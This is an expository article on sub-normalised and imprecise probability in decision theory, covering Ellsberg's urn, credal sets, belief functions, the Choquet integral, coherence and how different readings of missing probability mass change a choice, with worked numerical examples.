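# Sub-normalised and imprecise probability in robust decision making

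## What does it mean for probabilities to be sub-normalised or imprecise?

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In its standard form, each possible outcome has a single probability, and the probabilities sum to one. These probabilities are hard to assign with little information, so two families of models relax the requirements. Sub-normalised probabilities sum to less than one, leaving part of the total unassigned to any outcome. Imprecise probabilities replace the single assignment with a set of assignments, so the chance of rain might lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, with no best guess within that range.

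### Expected utility

Suppose an organiser must choose between holding a concert outdoors and holding it in a hall. Utility is a number for how good a result is. Outdoors in dry weather is worth 100, outdoors in rain is worth 0, and the hall is worth 60 whatever the weather. The organiser gives dry weather a probability of 0.7 and rain 0.3. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up:

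- outdoors: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- hall: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 60

The standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, so the concert goes outdoors. The choice changes if the probability of dry weather falls below 0.6, so it matters whether the organiser has real grounds for 0.7 rather than, say, 0.55. Often the evidence is too weak to support such a fine distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance of more than four degrees of global warming by 2080. Someone might put it at 0.75 but have no reason to prefer that figure to 0.75001. Calculating expected utility still requires a single figure, which the evidence doesn't provide.

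### A forecast with a gap in it

A forecaster might give 0.5 to dry weather and 0.3 to rain, leaving 0.2 unassigned. These numbers form a *sub-distribution*, which assigns outcomes non-negative numbers that sum to at most one. The *missing mass* is one minus that sum, here 0.2. An ordinary probability distribution is a sub-distribution with no missing mass. Writers on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research, call a sub-distribution a "contribution", as in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*.

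If the organiser puts these numbers into the old formula, outdoors scores 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the hall scores 0.8 × 60 = 48. The hall is worth 60 in either weather, but it scores only 48 because a fifth of the weight has no utility to multiply. This can also change the ranking. Outdoors wins narrowly here, but if the missing 0.2 all belonged to rain, the hall would win by 60 to 50. So the organiser first has to decide what the 0.2 stands for, which can't be determined from the forecast. It could be ignorance between dry and rain, an outcome nobody listed, or a forecast that breaks off.

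### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example of imprecise probability comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing black, λ, could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Every candidate distribution over red, black and yellow therefore has the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ).

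These candidates form a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The 60 balls allow only 61 mixtures of black and yellow, so convexity adds the values between them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary cases, here the urn with no black balls and the urn with no yellow ones. A credal set may contain a single distribution, which gives the standard model, or every distribution, which represents complete ignorance. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) presents these as the two extremes of the approach.

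The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The same idea works for any quantity $f$ that depends on the outcome, such as the payout of a bet. For a credal set $C$, the *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* of $f$ are

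$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in C}\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)f(\omega),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in C}\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)f(\omega).$$

A ticket that pays 3 on red and 6 on black has expected value 1 + 6λ, so its lower expectation is 1 and its upper expectation is 5. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, the two expectations are the lower and upper probabilities of the event.

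Lower probabilities don't add like ordinary probabilities. Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but "black or yellow" has 2/3, because any probability black loses goes to yellow. The three intervals for the single colours leave that fact out, so we have to represent the belief with the set of distributions rather than a list of intervals. The example also shows that sub-normalisation and imprecision are different. The lower probabilities of the three colours (1/3, 0, 0) form a sub-distribution with missing mass 2/3, but it doesn't rule out giving that mass to red. Capacities and belief functions can rule this out, because they put weights on groups of outcomes as well as single ones.

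Ellsberg was interested in how people bet. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black, many people choose red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". Each choice looks sensible alone, but an expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring the bet on red requires $r>b$, while preferring "black or yellow" requires $b+y>r+y$, and so $b>r$. Changing the utilities doesn't help, since each bet has only two results, winning and losing. In both choices people take the bet whose probability they know, which is also the bet with the higher lower expectation over the credal set (1/3 against 0, then 2/3 against 1/3).

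Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but that the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly". He tried the bets on leading theorists of the day. Leonard Savage was among those who stuck to the pattern, even though it violates his own axioms for expected utility.

The pattern appears in many experiments, but not in every subject. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, looked for points of indifference between the risky and the ambiguous bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among experiments suggesting that the pattern is rarer than people usually think. The same article reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation that a person who offers you a bet probably has some advantage over you, and people carry that suspicion over to urns where it doesn't apply. If they are right, the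 bets are weak evidence that reasonable people hold set-valued beliefs. Either way, no single probability distribution fits the pattern. As Katie Steele pointed out, this means the pattern can't be explained by people having exact probabilities that they can't introspect, because they would still bet in line with some distribution.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where the chooser does not. Betting on red involves risk, while betting on black involves Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal sets as a simple way to represent Knightian uncertainty.

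The urn example is simple because everyone agrees on the colours, the number of balls and the prize. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties cannot agree on a model, on probabilities or on how to value outcomes. For example, planners of a sea wall that has to last a century may disagree about how ice sheets behave and what a flooded district is worth. A credal set over one agreed list of outcomes captures only some of this disagreement.

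Doubts about numerical probability are old. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities cannot be measured and that some pairs cannot even be ranked. After the Second World War, the statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be specified only to within an interval. The statistician C. A. B. Smith contributed to the same line of work in 1961, and later that decade Arthur Dempster studied upper and lower probabilities, which Glenn Shafer developed into a theory of evidence. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities as states of belief in their own right. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he wrote that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Peter Walley's *Statistical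 Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought much of this work together and largely gave the field its name.

### Reasons for leaving the standard model

The most common reason for using a set of probabilities is thin evidence. A single distribution can give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses and for a coin nobody has ever tossed. With sets, the tested coin gets {0.5} and the untested one gets the whole interval [0, 1]. Defenders of precise probability reply that a single distribution already captures the difference, because one more toss would hardly change the belief about the tested coin but would change the belief about the other a good deal. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin today, and that preference doesn't look foolish. However, the width of the interval doesn't measure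 how little evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses tell you that a coin has opposite biases, you have plenty of evidence and a wide interval.

We can measure how much the evidence leaves open about a proposition $X$ by subtracting the lower probabilities of $X$ and not-$X$ from one. For black in Ellsberg's urn, this gives 1 − (0 + 1/3) = 2/3. If we treat the forecaster's 0.5 and 0.3 as lower probabilities, it gives 0.2, which is the missing mass. For a single distribution the result is always zero, so a person with precise probabilities can never represent the evidence as leaving a proposition open.

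Spreading probability evenly, the usual way to represent ignorance, gives different results depending on which quantity it is spread over. Jake Chandler's argument for this, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses pairs of inversely related quantities that describe the same thing, such as how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls out. Suppose the time is between one and two hours, so its reciprocal is between 1/2 and 1. If probability is spread evenly over the time, the reciprocal is in the upper half of its range only when the time is under 4/3 hours, which has probability 1/3. Spreading probability evenly over the reciprocal would make that probability 1/2. The set of all distributions is the same whichever quantity is used, but it rules nothing out.

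Averaging the opinions of experts who disagree can destroy a judgement they share. Suppose one expert gives $X$ and $Y$ each a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard $X$ and $Y$ as independent. The average gives $X$ and $Y$ a probability of 1/2 each, so independence would require the probability of both to be 1/4, but the averaged probability is (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18. Keeping both opinions in a set avoids replacing them with their average, but a convex set must contain that average as well, which enthusiasts for credal sets tend to overlook. This is harmless if only lower expectations are used, since the average of two expected values is never below the smaller one, but it may not be harmless for other uses of the set.

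Probability mass can go missing because some hypotheses stop making predictions. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by mixing the predictions of a vast collection of programs. Some programs never produce a next symbol, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can identify in advance the programs that always do. Suppose half the weight is on a program that treats the next binary digit as a fair coin flip and half is on a program that outputs nothing. The mixture gives 1/4 to "0" and 1/4 to "1", and the remaining 1/2 is assigned to neither. This gap is a by-product of considering every program rather than a deliberate choice.

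In all these cases the truth might still be among one's hypotheses, but often it isn't. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. For a Bayesian learner with a countable list of hypotheses, it amounts to giving the truth a probability above zero. The learner's predictions then converge on what actually happens, but without realizability they may never do so. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the learner gives heads on the next flip a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips in fact alternate, this prediction settles at 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.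 After 31 flips the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run it gives tails a probability of about 0.66, but the next 64 flips are all heads. The same error recurs at the start of every later run, however much data the learner has.

Adding hypotheses such as doubling runs to the list has limits, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one reason. Realizability needs a learner more expressive than its environment, which is impossible when the environment contains other agents as capable as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism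 for AI Alignment* objected to a related claim, that a learner is in trouble whenever the world is too complex for it to simulate. The commenter's example was a black box that finds either the largest fully connected group of points in a network or the largest fully unconnected group. Both problems are hard, but a learner can find out which one the box solves by submitting a single network in which every point connects to every other. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses that is both writable and learnable will contain an exact description of the universe.

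Kosoy and Pathak respond by letting each hypothesis be a partial description, with a credal set covering whatever it leaves open. One such hypothesis is "every second flip lands heads." Their theory still assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, but this realizability assumption is much easier to satisfy, because a partial description can be true of a sequence that no program could generate.

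## How do the formal models fit together?

One family of models covers both the forecaster who leaves 0.2 unassigned and Ellsberg's urn, with its 60 balls in unknown proportion. The table lists these models from narrowest to most general, and each can express everything the models above it can. The order comes from a longer one that Walley used in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) to argue that the most popular models cannot express some common kinds of uncertainty.

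| Model | What you specify | A case that the narrower models cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Probability measure | one probability per event, adding up over separate events | – |
| Belief function | masses on groups of outcomes as well as single ones | Ellsberg's urn |
| 2-monotone capacity | a weight for each event, subject to an inequality about overlaps | the probability bounds for a certain football match |
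| Coherent lower probability | the smallest probability each event gets from some set of distributions | two fair coin tosses with an unknown link |
| Lower prevision | a lower expectation for every bet | "a win is at least as probable as a draw" |
| Set of desirable gambles | the bets you would accept | what to believe after an event with lower probability zero |

### Turning missing mass into a credal set

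A *capacity* gives every event a weight between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the whole list of outcomes gets 1, and an event never gets less weight than any event it contains. The weights of dry and rain don't have to sum to 1.

A *belief function* is a capacity built from non-negative masses that sum to one. A mass can sit on a group of outcomes without being divided among them. To find the weight of an event $A$, add up the masses of all the groups that lie entirely inside it:

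$$\nu(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B).$$

The masses determine the belief function completely, as *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) notes. In Ellsberg's urn, red has mass 1/3 and the group "black or yellow" has mass 2/3. The belief function therefore assigns 0 to black alone and 2/3 to "black or yellow", as in the table of lower probabilities for the urn.

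The forecaster assigns 0.5 to dry and 0.3 to rain. One way to read the missing 0.2 is as ignorance about which of the two will happen. On that reading, we can assign the 0.2 to the set "dry or rain". Dry and rain keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and all the weights now sum to 1.

The *core* of a capacity is the set of probability distributions that give each event at least the weight the capacity gives it. Here dry must get at least 0.5 and rain at least 0.3, so the probability of dry can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Each distribution in the core corresponds to a different way of dividing the remaining 0.2 between dry and rain.

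The same conversion works for any sub-distribution $q$ with missing mass $\delta$. Its core consists of all distributions $q+\delta r$, where $r$ is any probability distribution, and the lower expectation of a bet $f$ is

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sum_{\omega}q(\omega)f(\omega)+\delta\min_{\omega}f(\omega).$$

For each bet, the missing mass goes to the worst outcome. For the concert organiser, the hall now scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 60 instead of 48. The outdoor option stays at 50, because its worst outcome is worth 0.

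The same numbers also come from rescaling the forecast to sum to one, which gives 0.625 for dry and 0.375 for rain, and then putting weight 0.8 on that distribution and 0.2 on complete ignorance. Quaeghebeur's lecture course *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) calls this mixture "linear-vacuous". Not every belief function has this form; the one for Ellsberg's urn, for example, does not, because its 2/3 can go to black or yellow but not to red.

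### The Choquet integral

Expected value needs probabilities that add up, so capacities need something else. The *Choquet integral* starts with the lowest payoff, which you are sure to get. It then adds each step up to a higher payoff, multiplied by the weight of getting at least that much. For payoffs $x_1<x_2<\dots<x_n$,

$$\int f\,d\nu = x_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}(x_i-x_{i-1})\,\nu(f\ge x_i).$$

Suppose a bet pays 10 if it is dry and 2 if it rains. The guaranteed payoff is 2, and the extra 8 if it is dry is worth 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the total is 6. The core gives the same value. If $p$ is the probability of dry, the expected payoff is $10p+2(1-p)=2+8p$, which is smallest at $p=0.5$ because $p$ runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

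A bet with the payoffs swapped, 2 if dry and 10 if rain, has a value of 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4. The minimum is now at $p=0.7$, so the distribution that gives the minimum depends on the bet. Someone who holds both bets receives 12 whatever the weather, but the separate values add up to only 10.4. The Choquet integral can therefore value a hedged combination above the sum of its parts, which ordinary expected value never does. The values still add up for bets whose payoffs never move in opposite directions. According to *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025), David Schmeidler proved in 1986 that the Choquet integral is the only way of valuing bets that has this property and two mild ones: a bet is never worth less than one that pays no more in any outcome, and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1.

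The agreement at 6 is an instance of a theorem. A capacity is *2-monotone* if, for all events $A$ and $B$,

$$\nu(A\cup B)+\nu(A\cap B)\ \ge\ \nu(A)+\nu(B).$$

For a 2-monotone capacity, the Choquet integral of any bet equals the bet's smallest expected value over the core. Every belief function is 2-monotone, so the equality holds for every sub-distribution converted to a belief function.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) credits the equality to a 1974 result by Freddy Delbaen. It also shows that, without 2-monotonicity, the integral of a lower probability can't exceed the smallest expected value over the credal set behind it, but can fall below it. Each step in the sum uses the smallest probability of reaching that payoff, and these probabilities may come from different distributions, so the total can be lower than any single distribution would give. With 2-monotonicity,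 one distribution in the core gives the smallest probability at every step. We can build this distribution by going through the outcomes from the best payoff down and giving each one the amount it adds to the weight of the group so far. For the first bet, dry gets 0.5 and rain gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the expected value is again 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

### Betting prices, sure loss and coherence

The usual argument for these constraints treats beliefs as prices for bets. Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) sets out the precise version, in which if you refuse a bet at some price, you must accept the other side at any better price. You therefore effectively have one price at which you switch from buying to selling. Bruno de Finetti showed that you avoid a guaranteed loss only if such prices obey the probability axioms.

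Imprecise probability drops the requirement to take one side of a bet or the other. In Quaeghebeur's version, the lower expectation of a bet is the price below which you would buy it, and the upper expectation is the price above which you would sell it. The forecaster would buy a ticket that pays 1 if it is dry at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any price above 0.7, but would do neither between those prices. The 0.7 follows from the price for rain, because you gain 0.7 if it rains and lose 0.3 if it doesn't, whether you sell a dry ticket for 0.7 or buy a rain ticket for 0.3.

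Prices *avoid sure loss* if no combination of acceptable deals loses money in every outcome. If the forecaster would pay 0.6 for a dry ticket and 0.5 for a rain ticket, someone could sell him both for 1.1. Only one of them will pay 1, so he loses 0.1 whatever the weather. The core is then empty, because no distribution can give dry 0.6 and rain 0.5.

*Coherence* is stricter. A bet that pays 10 if dry and 2 if rain is worth the same as a sure 2 plus eight tickets that each pay 1 if dry. A forecaster who would pay up to 0.5 for each ticket is therefore committed to paying up to 6 for the bet. If he says his limit is 5, nobody can exploit him, but that limit is lower than his ticket price implies. The *natural extension* of a set of prices is the highest buying price that they jointly imply for each bet, and the prices are coherent when every stated price already equals it. Walley gives an equivalent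 test, which is that some set of probability distributions must have the stated prices as its smallest expected values for the bets.

Bradley grants that betting behaviour may not follow belief this closely. He quotes Alan Hájek's view that being open to a sure loss "dramatizes an inconsistency in the attitudes of an agent". The forecaster who says 5 illustrates why the defence has to rest on consistency, since his mistake costs him no money.

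### Two tosses with an unknown link

Coherent lower probabilities need not be 2-monotone, as Walley shows with an example of two coin tosses. Each toss is fair on its own, but the two may depend on each other in any way. For instance, someone might toss the coin the first time and then place it by hand, either to match the first result or to show the opposite. Matching gives probability 1/2 each to heads-heads and tails-tails, while showing the opposite gives 1/2 each to heads-tails and tails-heads. The credal set consists of these two distributions and all their weighted averages.

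Heads has lower probability 1/2 on each of the two tosses. "Both heads" has lower probability 0, because the results may always differ, and "at least one head" has lower probability 1/2, because they may always match. For 2-monotonicity, the last two numbers would have to sum to at least 1, but they sum to 1/2.

Suppose a ticket pays 1 for each head. Its expected value is exactly 1 under every distribution in the set, since each toss contributes 1/2. The Choquet integral gives 1 × 1/2 + 1 × 0 = 1/2. The 1/2 comes from the case where the results match and the 0 from the case where they are opposite, but no single distribution gives both. A bettor using the Choquet value would refuse to pay 0.9 for the ticket, despite valuing the payoff from each toss at 0.5.

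The Choquet integral produces coherent lower expectations for all bets only when the lower probabilities are 2-monotone. Walley wrote in 1999 that, in his experience, most coherent lower probabilities in applications are not 2-monotone. This is one practitioner's impression, but it is a good reason to check the condition before using the integral.

### Why bounds on events are not enough

Even when the Choquet integral works, the bounds that go into it may leave out something the person knows. In another of Walley's examples, someone makes three judgements about a football match:

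- the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win
- a win is at least as probable as a draw
- a draw is at least as probable as a loss

The distributions that satisfy all three form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw have probability 1/2 each. At another, a win has probability 1/2, while a draw and a loss have 1/4 each. At the third, all three results are equally likely. The probability of a win therefore ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and a loss from 0 to 1/3.

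These bounds are 2-monotone, as all coherent lower probabilities on three outcomes are, but they are not a belief function. The masses calculated from them include −1/12 on the set of all three outcomes, and a belief function can't have negative masses.

If we keep the bounds but drop the judgements, more distributions are allowed. One of them gives a win probability 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6, which respects every bound but makes a draw more probable than a win. Consider a bet that wins 1 if the home team wins and loses 1 if it draws. Under the original judgements its lower expectation is 0, because a win is at least as probable as a draw. Under the bounds alone it falls to 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The Choquet integral is also −1/6, as the theorem requires, because that is the minimum over the core. But the core is larger than the set of distributions the person had in mind. *Optimal Transport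 for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) points out that this is generally the case when a credal set comes from a finite list of distributions.

The missing information also matters when we update on evidence. If we learn that the home team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the judgements but 2/5 under the bounds. In the coin example, the bounds capture the original credal set, but once we learn that at least one toss was heads, the updated bounds no longer capture the updated set. Every distribution in the updated set gives heads-tails and tails-heads equal probability, while the updated bounds require only that each probability lie between 0 and 1/2.

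Walley therefore thought it a mistake to treat lower probabilities of events as the basic description of belief. He attributed their popularity to a habit carried over from ordinary probability, where the probabilities of events determine every expected value. With imprecise probabilities, bounds on the probabilities of events don't always determine the bounds on expected values, so a description of belief has to include more than the bounds for events.

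### Lower previsions and desirable gambles

A *lower prevision* gives a lower expectation to bets directly, including bets that pay different amounts in different outcomes. "A win is at least as probable as a draw" becomes the statement that the bet on a win against a draw has a lower expectation of at least 0. If the lower prevision covers all bets, coherence comes down to three conditions:

$$\underline{E}(f)\ge\min f,\qquad \underline{E}(cf)=c\,\underline{E}(f)\ \text{ for } c>0,\qquad \underline{E}(f+g)\ge\underline{E}(f)+\underline{E}(g).$$

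The last condition allows for hedging, as with the bets worth 6 and 4.4 separately but 12 together. Each coherent lower prevision on all bets corresponds to exactly one credal set, so we can use whichever description is more convenient. Adding weighted averages of the distributions already in a set never changes its lower expectations, so knowing that the second toss either matches the first or is its opposite leads to the same prices as knowing nothing about how the tosses are related.

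Walley's most general models include *sets of desirable gambles*, where a gamble is any bet with bounded payoffs. Each set contains the gambles you would accept. It must include every gamble that might gain and can't lose, and exclude every gamble that might lose and can't gain. It must also include every positive multiple of a gamble in the set and the sum of any two gambles in the set. A gamble's lower expectation is the upper limit on what you could pay for it and still find the deal acceptable.

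This list can settle questions that a credal set leaves open. Suppose that in the coin example we learn that the two results matched, but not whether they were heads or tails. The lower probability of a match was 0, since the results might always be opposite. Bayes' rule would divide by zero for the distribution in which they always are. Coherence then allows the lower probability of two heads given a match to be anything from 0 to 1/2.

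Two people can have identical credal sets but different lists. A gamble that wins 2 on two heads and loses 1 on two tails has an expected value of 1/2 if the results match and 0 if they are opposite. One person may accept every gamble whose expected value is positive if the results match and zero or better if they are opposite. The other may insist on a positive expected value in both cases, unless the gamble can't lose. After learning that the results matched, the first person gives two heads a probability of exactly 1/2, while the second is completely ignorant about whether they were heads or tails.

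Walley considered the objection that such differences are too small to matter because they make no measurable difference to expected utility before the observation. He answered that they can become important once the event has happened. A lower probability of 0 also means only that there is no evidence for the event yet, which is much more common than an actual probability of 0. He still judged lower previsions adequate for the great majority of applications in which the utilities are known precisely, and recommended desirable gambles mainly as the basis for a unified theory.

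### Recent foundational work

*Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) tries to answer some of Walley's criticisms while still describing belief through probabilities. It represents belief by a collection of constraints, such as "the probability of a match is above 0". The collection also contains every constraint that follows from finitely many of its members. Such a collection can make sense even if no single distribution satisfies all of it. For instance, it could require a probability to be above 0 but below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where any finite number of the constraints can hold together but not all of them.

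Other work computes with credal sets when the events themselves are vague. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) describes an event by two disjoint regions: the outcomes definitely inside it and the outcomes definitely outside it. In one example, a sensor reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Readings from 0.8 to 0.85 are definitely critical, while readings below 0.7 or above 0.95 are definitely not. The probability of a critical reading is therefore between 0.05 and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, even though the distribution is exact. With a credal set, the lower bound is the smallest probability of the inside region, and the upper bound is one minus the smallest probability of the outside region.

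Edalat and colleagues prove that the map from credal sets and events to intervals is *Scott-continuous*. This means that better information never widens the interval, and that the intervals from a series of improving approximations converge on the interval for the exact description. A program can therefore start from a rough outer approximation of the credal set and get wide but correct bounds. Bounds on events alone would not preserve the football judgements, but the framework also keeps the credal set they come from. The authors leave sequential decisions to future work.

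*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a small programming language in which a coin flip can have an unknown bias. Existing languages for discrete probability compile a program into a diagram of its possible runs and attach a weight to each flip. The weight of an imprecise flip is left unspecified, so the same diagram can produce either exact results or intervals. The language also names each source of ignorance, so swapping two unrelated lines of a program doesn't change its result. The standard construction with convex sets doesn't guarantee this.

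Some newer models fall outside Walley's order. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also evaluates options by a lower expectation, but each member of its sets is a measure paired with a constant that is added to every expected value. Doubling a bet's payoffs doesn't double that constant, so in general these models violate the scaling condition that every coherent lower prevision satisfies.

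## What does the missing probability stand for, and does it change the choice?

Turning the forecaster's missing 0.2 into a credal set assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how to divide it between dry and rain. But probability can be missing for other reasons, and some of them lead to a different choice.

Suppose you must pick one of two contracts, with payoffs in utility. Act A pays 10 if it is dry and 2 if it rains, while act B pays 6.5 in both cases. With 0.5 on dry and 0.3 on rain, the assigned probabilities contribute 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6 to the value of A and 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.2 to the value of B. The rest has to come from the missing mass. For a sub-distribution $q$ with missing mass $\delta$, an act $f$ is worth

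$$V(f)=\sum_{\omega}q(\omega)f(\omega)+\delta\,v(f),$$

where $v(f)$ is the value of the act in whatever case the missing mass stands for.

| What the missing 0.2 stands for | Value of the act in that case | A | B | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the process stops | 0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | A |
| ignorance, assuming the worst | the act's lowest payoff | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |
| ignorance, split equally | the average of the act's payoffs | 6.8 | 6.5 | A |
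| conflict or a defect, normalised away | the same as in the other cases | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| a contradiction | 10, the best payoff available | 7.6 | 7.2 | A |
| weather left off the list | unknown: $x$ for A, $y$ for B | 5.6 + 0.2$x$ | 5.2 + 0.2$y$ | depends on $x$ and $y$ |

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) puts many of the standard rules in this form, with a separate value for each mass on a group of outcomes. *Normalising* fits less well because it rescales the assigned probabilities to sum to one (0.625 for dry and 0.375 for rain), so the value of the missing mass depends on all the other probabilities.

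If the missing 0.2 does belong to dry and rain, the choice depends only on how much of it belongs to dry. A is better whenever dry gets more than 0.0625, or about 31 per cent of the missing mass. Assuming the worst gives dry none of it, splitting it equally gives dry 0.1, and normalising gives dry 0.125, so A is better under the last two rules but not the first.

### Stopping and the zero of utility

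The 0.2 might be the chance that the company behind both contracts goes bankrupt overnight and pays nobody. Records of similar companies could support such a figure. Being paid nothing is worth 0, so A has the higher expected value, 5.6 against 5.2 for B. Giving bankruptcy a different value wouldn't change the order, because it would add the same amount to both.

The value of stopping does matter when one act avoids the risk. Suppose act C pays 5.8 in cash today, so it has no missing mass. C beats A by 5.8 to 5.6. If we subtract 10 from every payoff to measure each as a shortfall from the best one, A pays 0 if it is dry and −8 if it rains, so it scores 0.3 × (−8) = −2.4. C scores −4.2, so A now wins, although the contracts have not changed.

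The reversal follows from adding a constant $c$ to every payoff:

$$\sum_{\omega}q(\omega)\bigl(f(\omega)+c\bigr)=\sum_{\omega}q(\omega)f(\omega)+(1-\delta)\,c.$$

Each act's score changes by $c$ times its assigned mass, which is 0.8$c$ for A and $c$ for C. The two acts tie at $c=-1$, and A scores higher when $c$ is below $-1$.

Expected utility with a complete distribution can't produce this reversal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on preferences, does not fix the unit or the zero of utility. A ranking that depends on the zero therefore depends on something the preferences don't determine. In the example, the subtraction changed every payoff except the bankruptcy payoff, which stayed at 0. If that payoff also drops to −10, A scores −2.4 − 2 = −4.4 and C is ahead again by 0.2.

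The remedy is to list stopping as an outcome and give it a utility, so that no probability is missing. Leaving it out still gives it a utility of 0, which makes stopping the best possible result if all the other payoffs are negative. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work in which learning agents with negative rewards become suicidal.

The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, because it assigns the missing mass one of the act's own payoffs, which shifts along with the others. A ranks above C both before the subtraction (6.0 against 5.8) and after it (−4.0 against −4.2). The equal split and normalising are also unaffected.

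Infra-Bayesian theory uses a fixed zero by design when it models a predictor of the agent's own choice. The missing probability can then stand for a logical contradiction. The calculation uses losses, and 0 is the smallest possible loss, so a contradictory case has zero loss, which is equivalent to the best payoff. This doesn't imply that the case would be good for the agent, since it can't happen.

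### Splitting ignorance equally

If the 0.2 does stand for ignorance, you don't have to assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter propose reading missing mass as ignorance, but they concede that this doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Philippe Smets developed an alternative, the *transferable belief model*. Like a belief function, it puts masses on groups of outcomes, but it doesn't assume that the masses are bounds on some true probability distribution. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) states that Smets's model is not a model of upper and lower probabilities.

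You don't need to turn such beliefs into probabilities until you have to bet. The *pignistic transformation* (from *pignus*, Latin for a bet) then divides the mass on each group equally among its members. The forecaster's 0.2 is split into 0.1 for dry and 0.1 for rain, which brings their totals to 0.6 and 0.4 and makes A worth 6.8.

Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, derived the equal split from a condition about combined bets. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two forecasts applies. One gives dry a probability of 1, and the other gives rain 0.2 and leaves 0.8 open between dry and rain. You could convert each forecast into betting probabilities and then average them, or average the forecasts and then convert. Smets required both orders to give the same answer. The equal split gives dry 0.7 either way, while normalising gives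 it 0.5 if you convert first and about 0.83 (0.5/0.6) if you average first.

This condition forces the transformation to treat each mass separately. Smets also required that renaming the outcomes make no difference, so each member of a group must get an equal share of the group's mass. Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept the condition about order.

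Renaming outcomes makes no difference, but subdividing them does. If the forecaster splits rain into drizzle, showers and storms, the missing 0.2 is divided among four kinds of weather and dry gets only 0.05. A's value falls to 6.4, so B wins, even though A still pays 2 in all three kinds of rain. Smets's answer was that you have to choose a "betting frame", the list of outcomes for the bet, before you convert anything. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* objects that it isn't always clear how to choose one. It also reports a result by Wilson that, over all possible subdivisions, the value of an act ranges between its lower and upper expectations. For A, that range is 6.0 to 7.6, so the list of outcomes is in effect an adjustable setting of the equal split.

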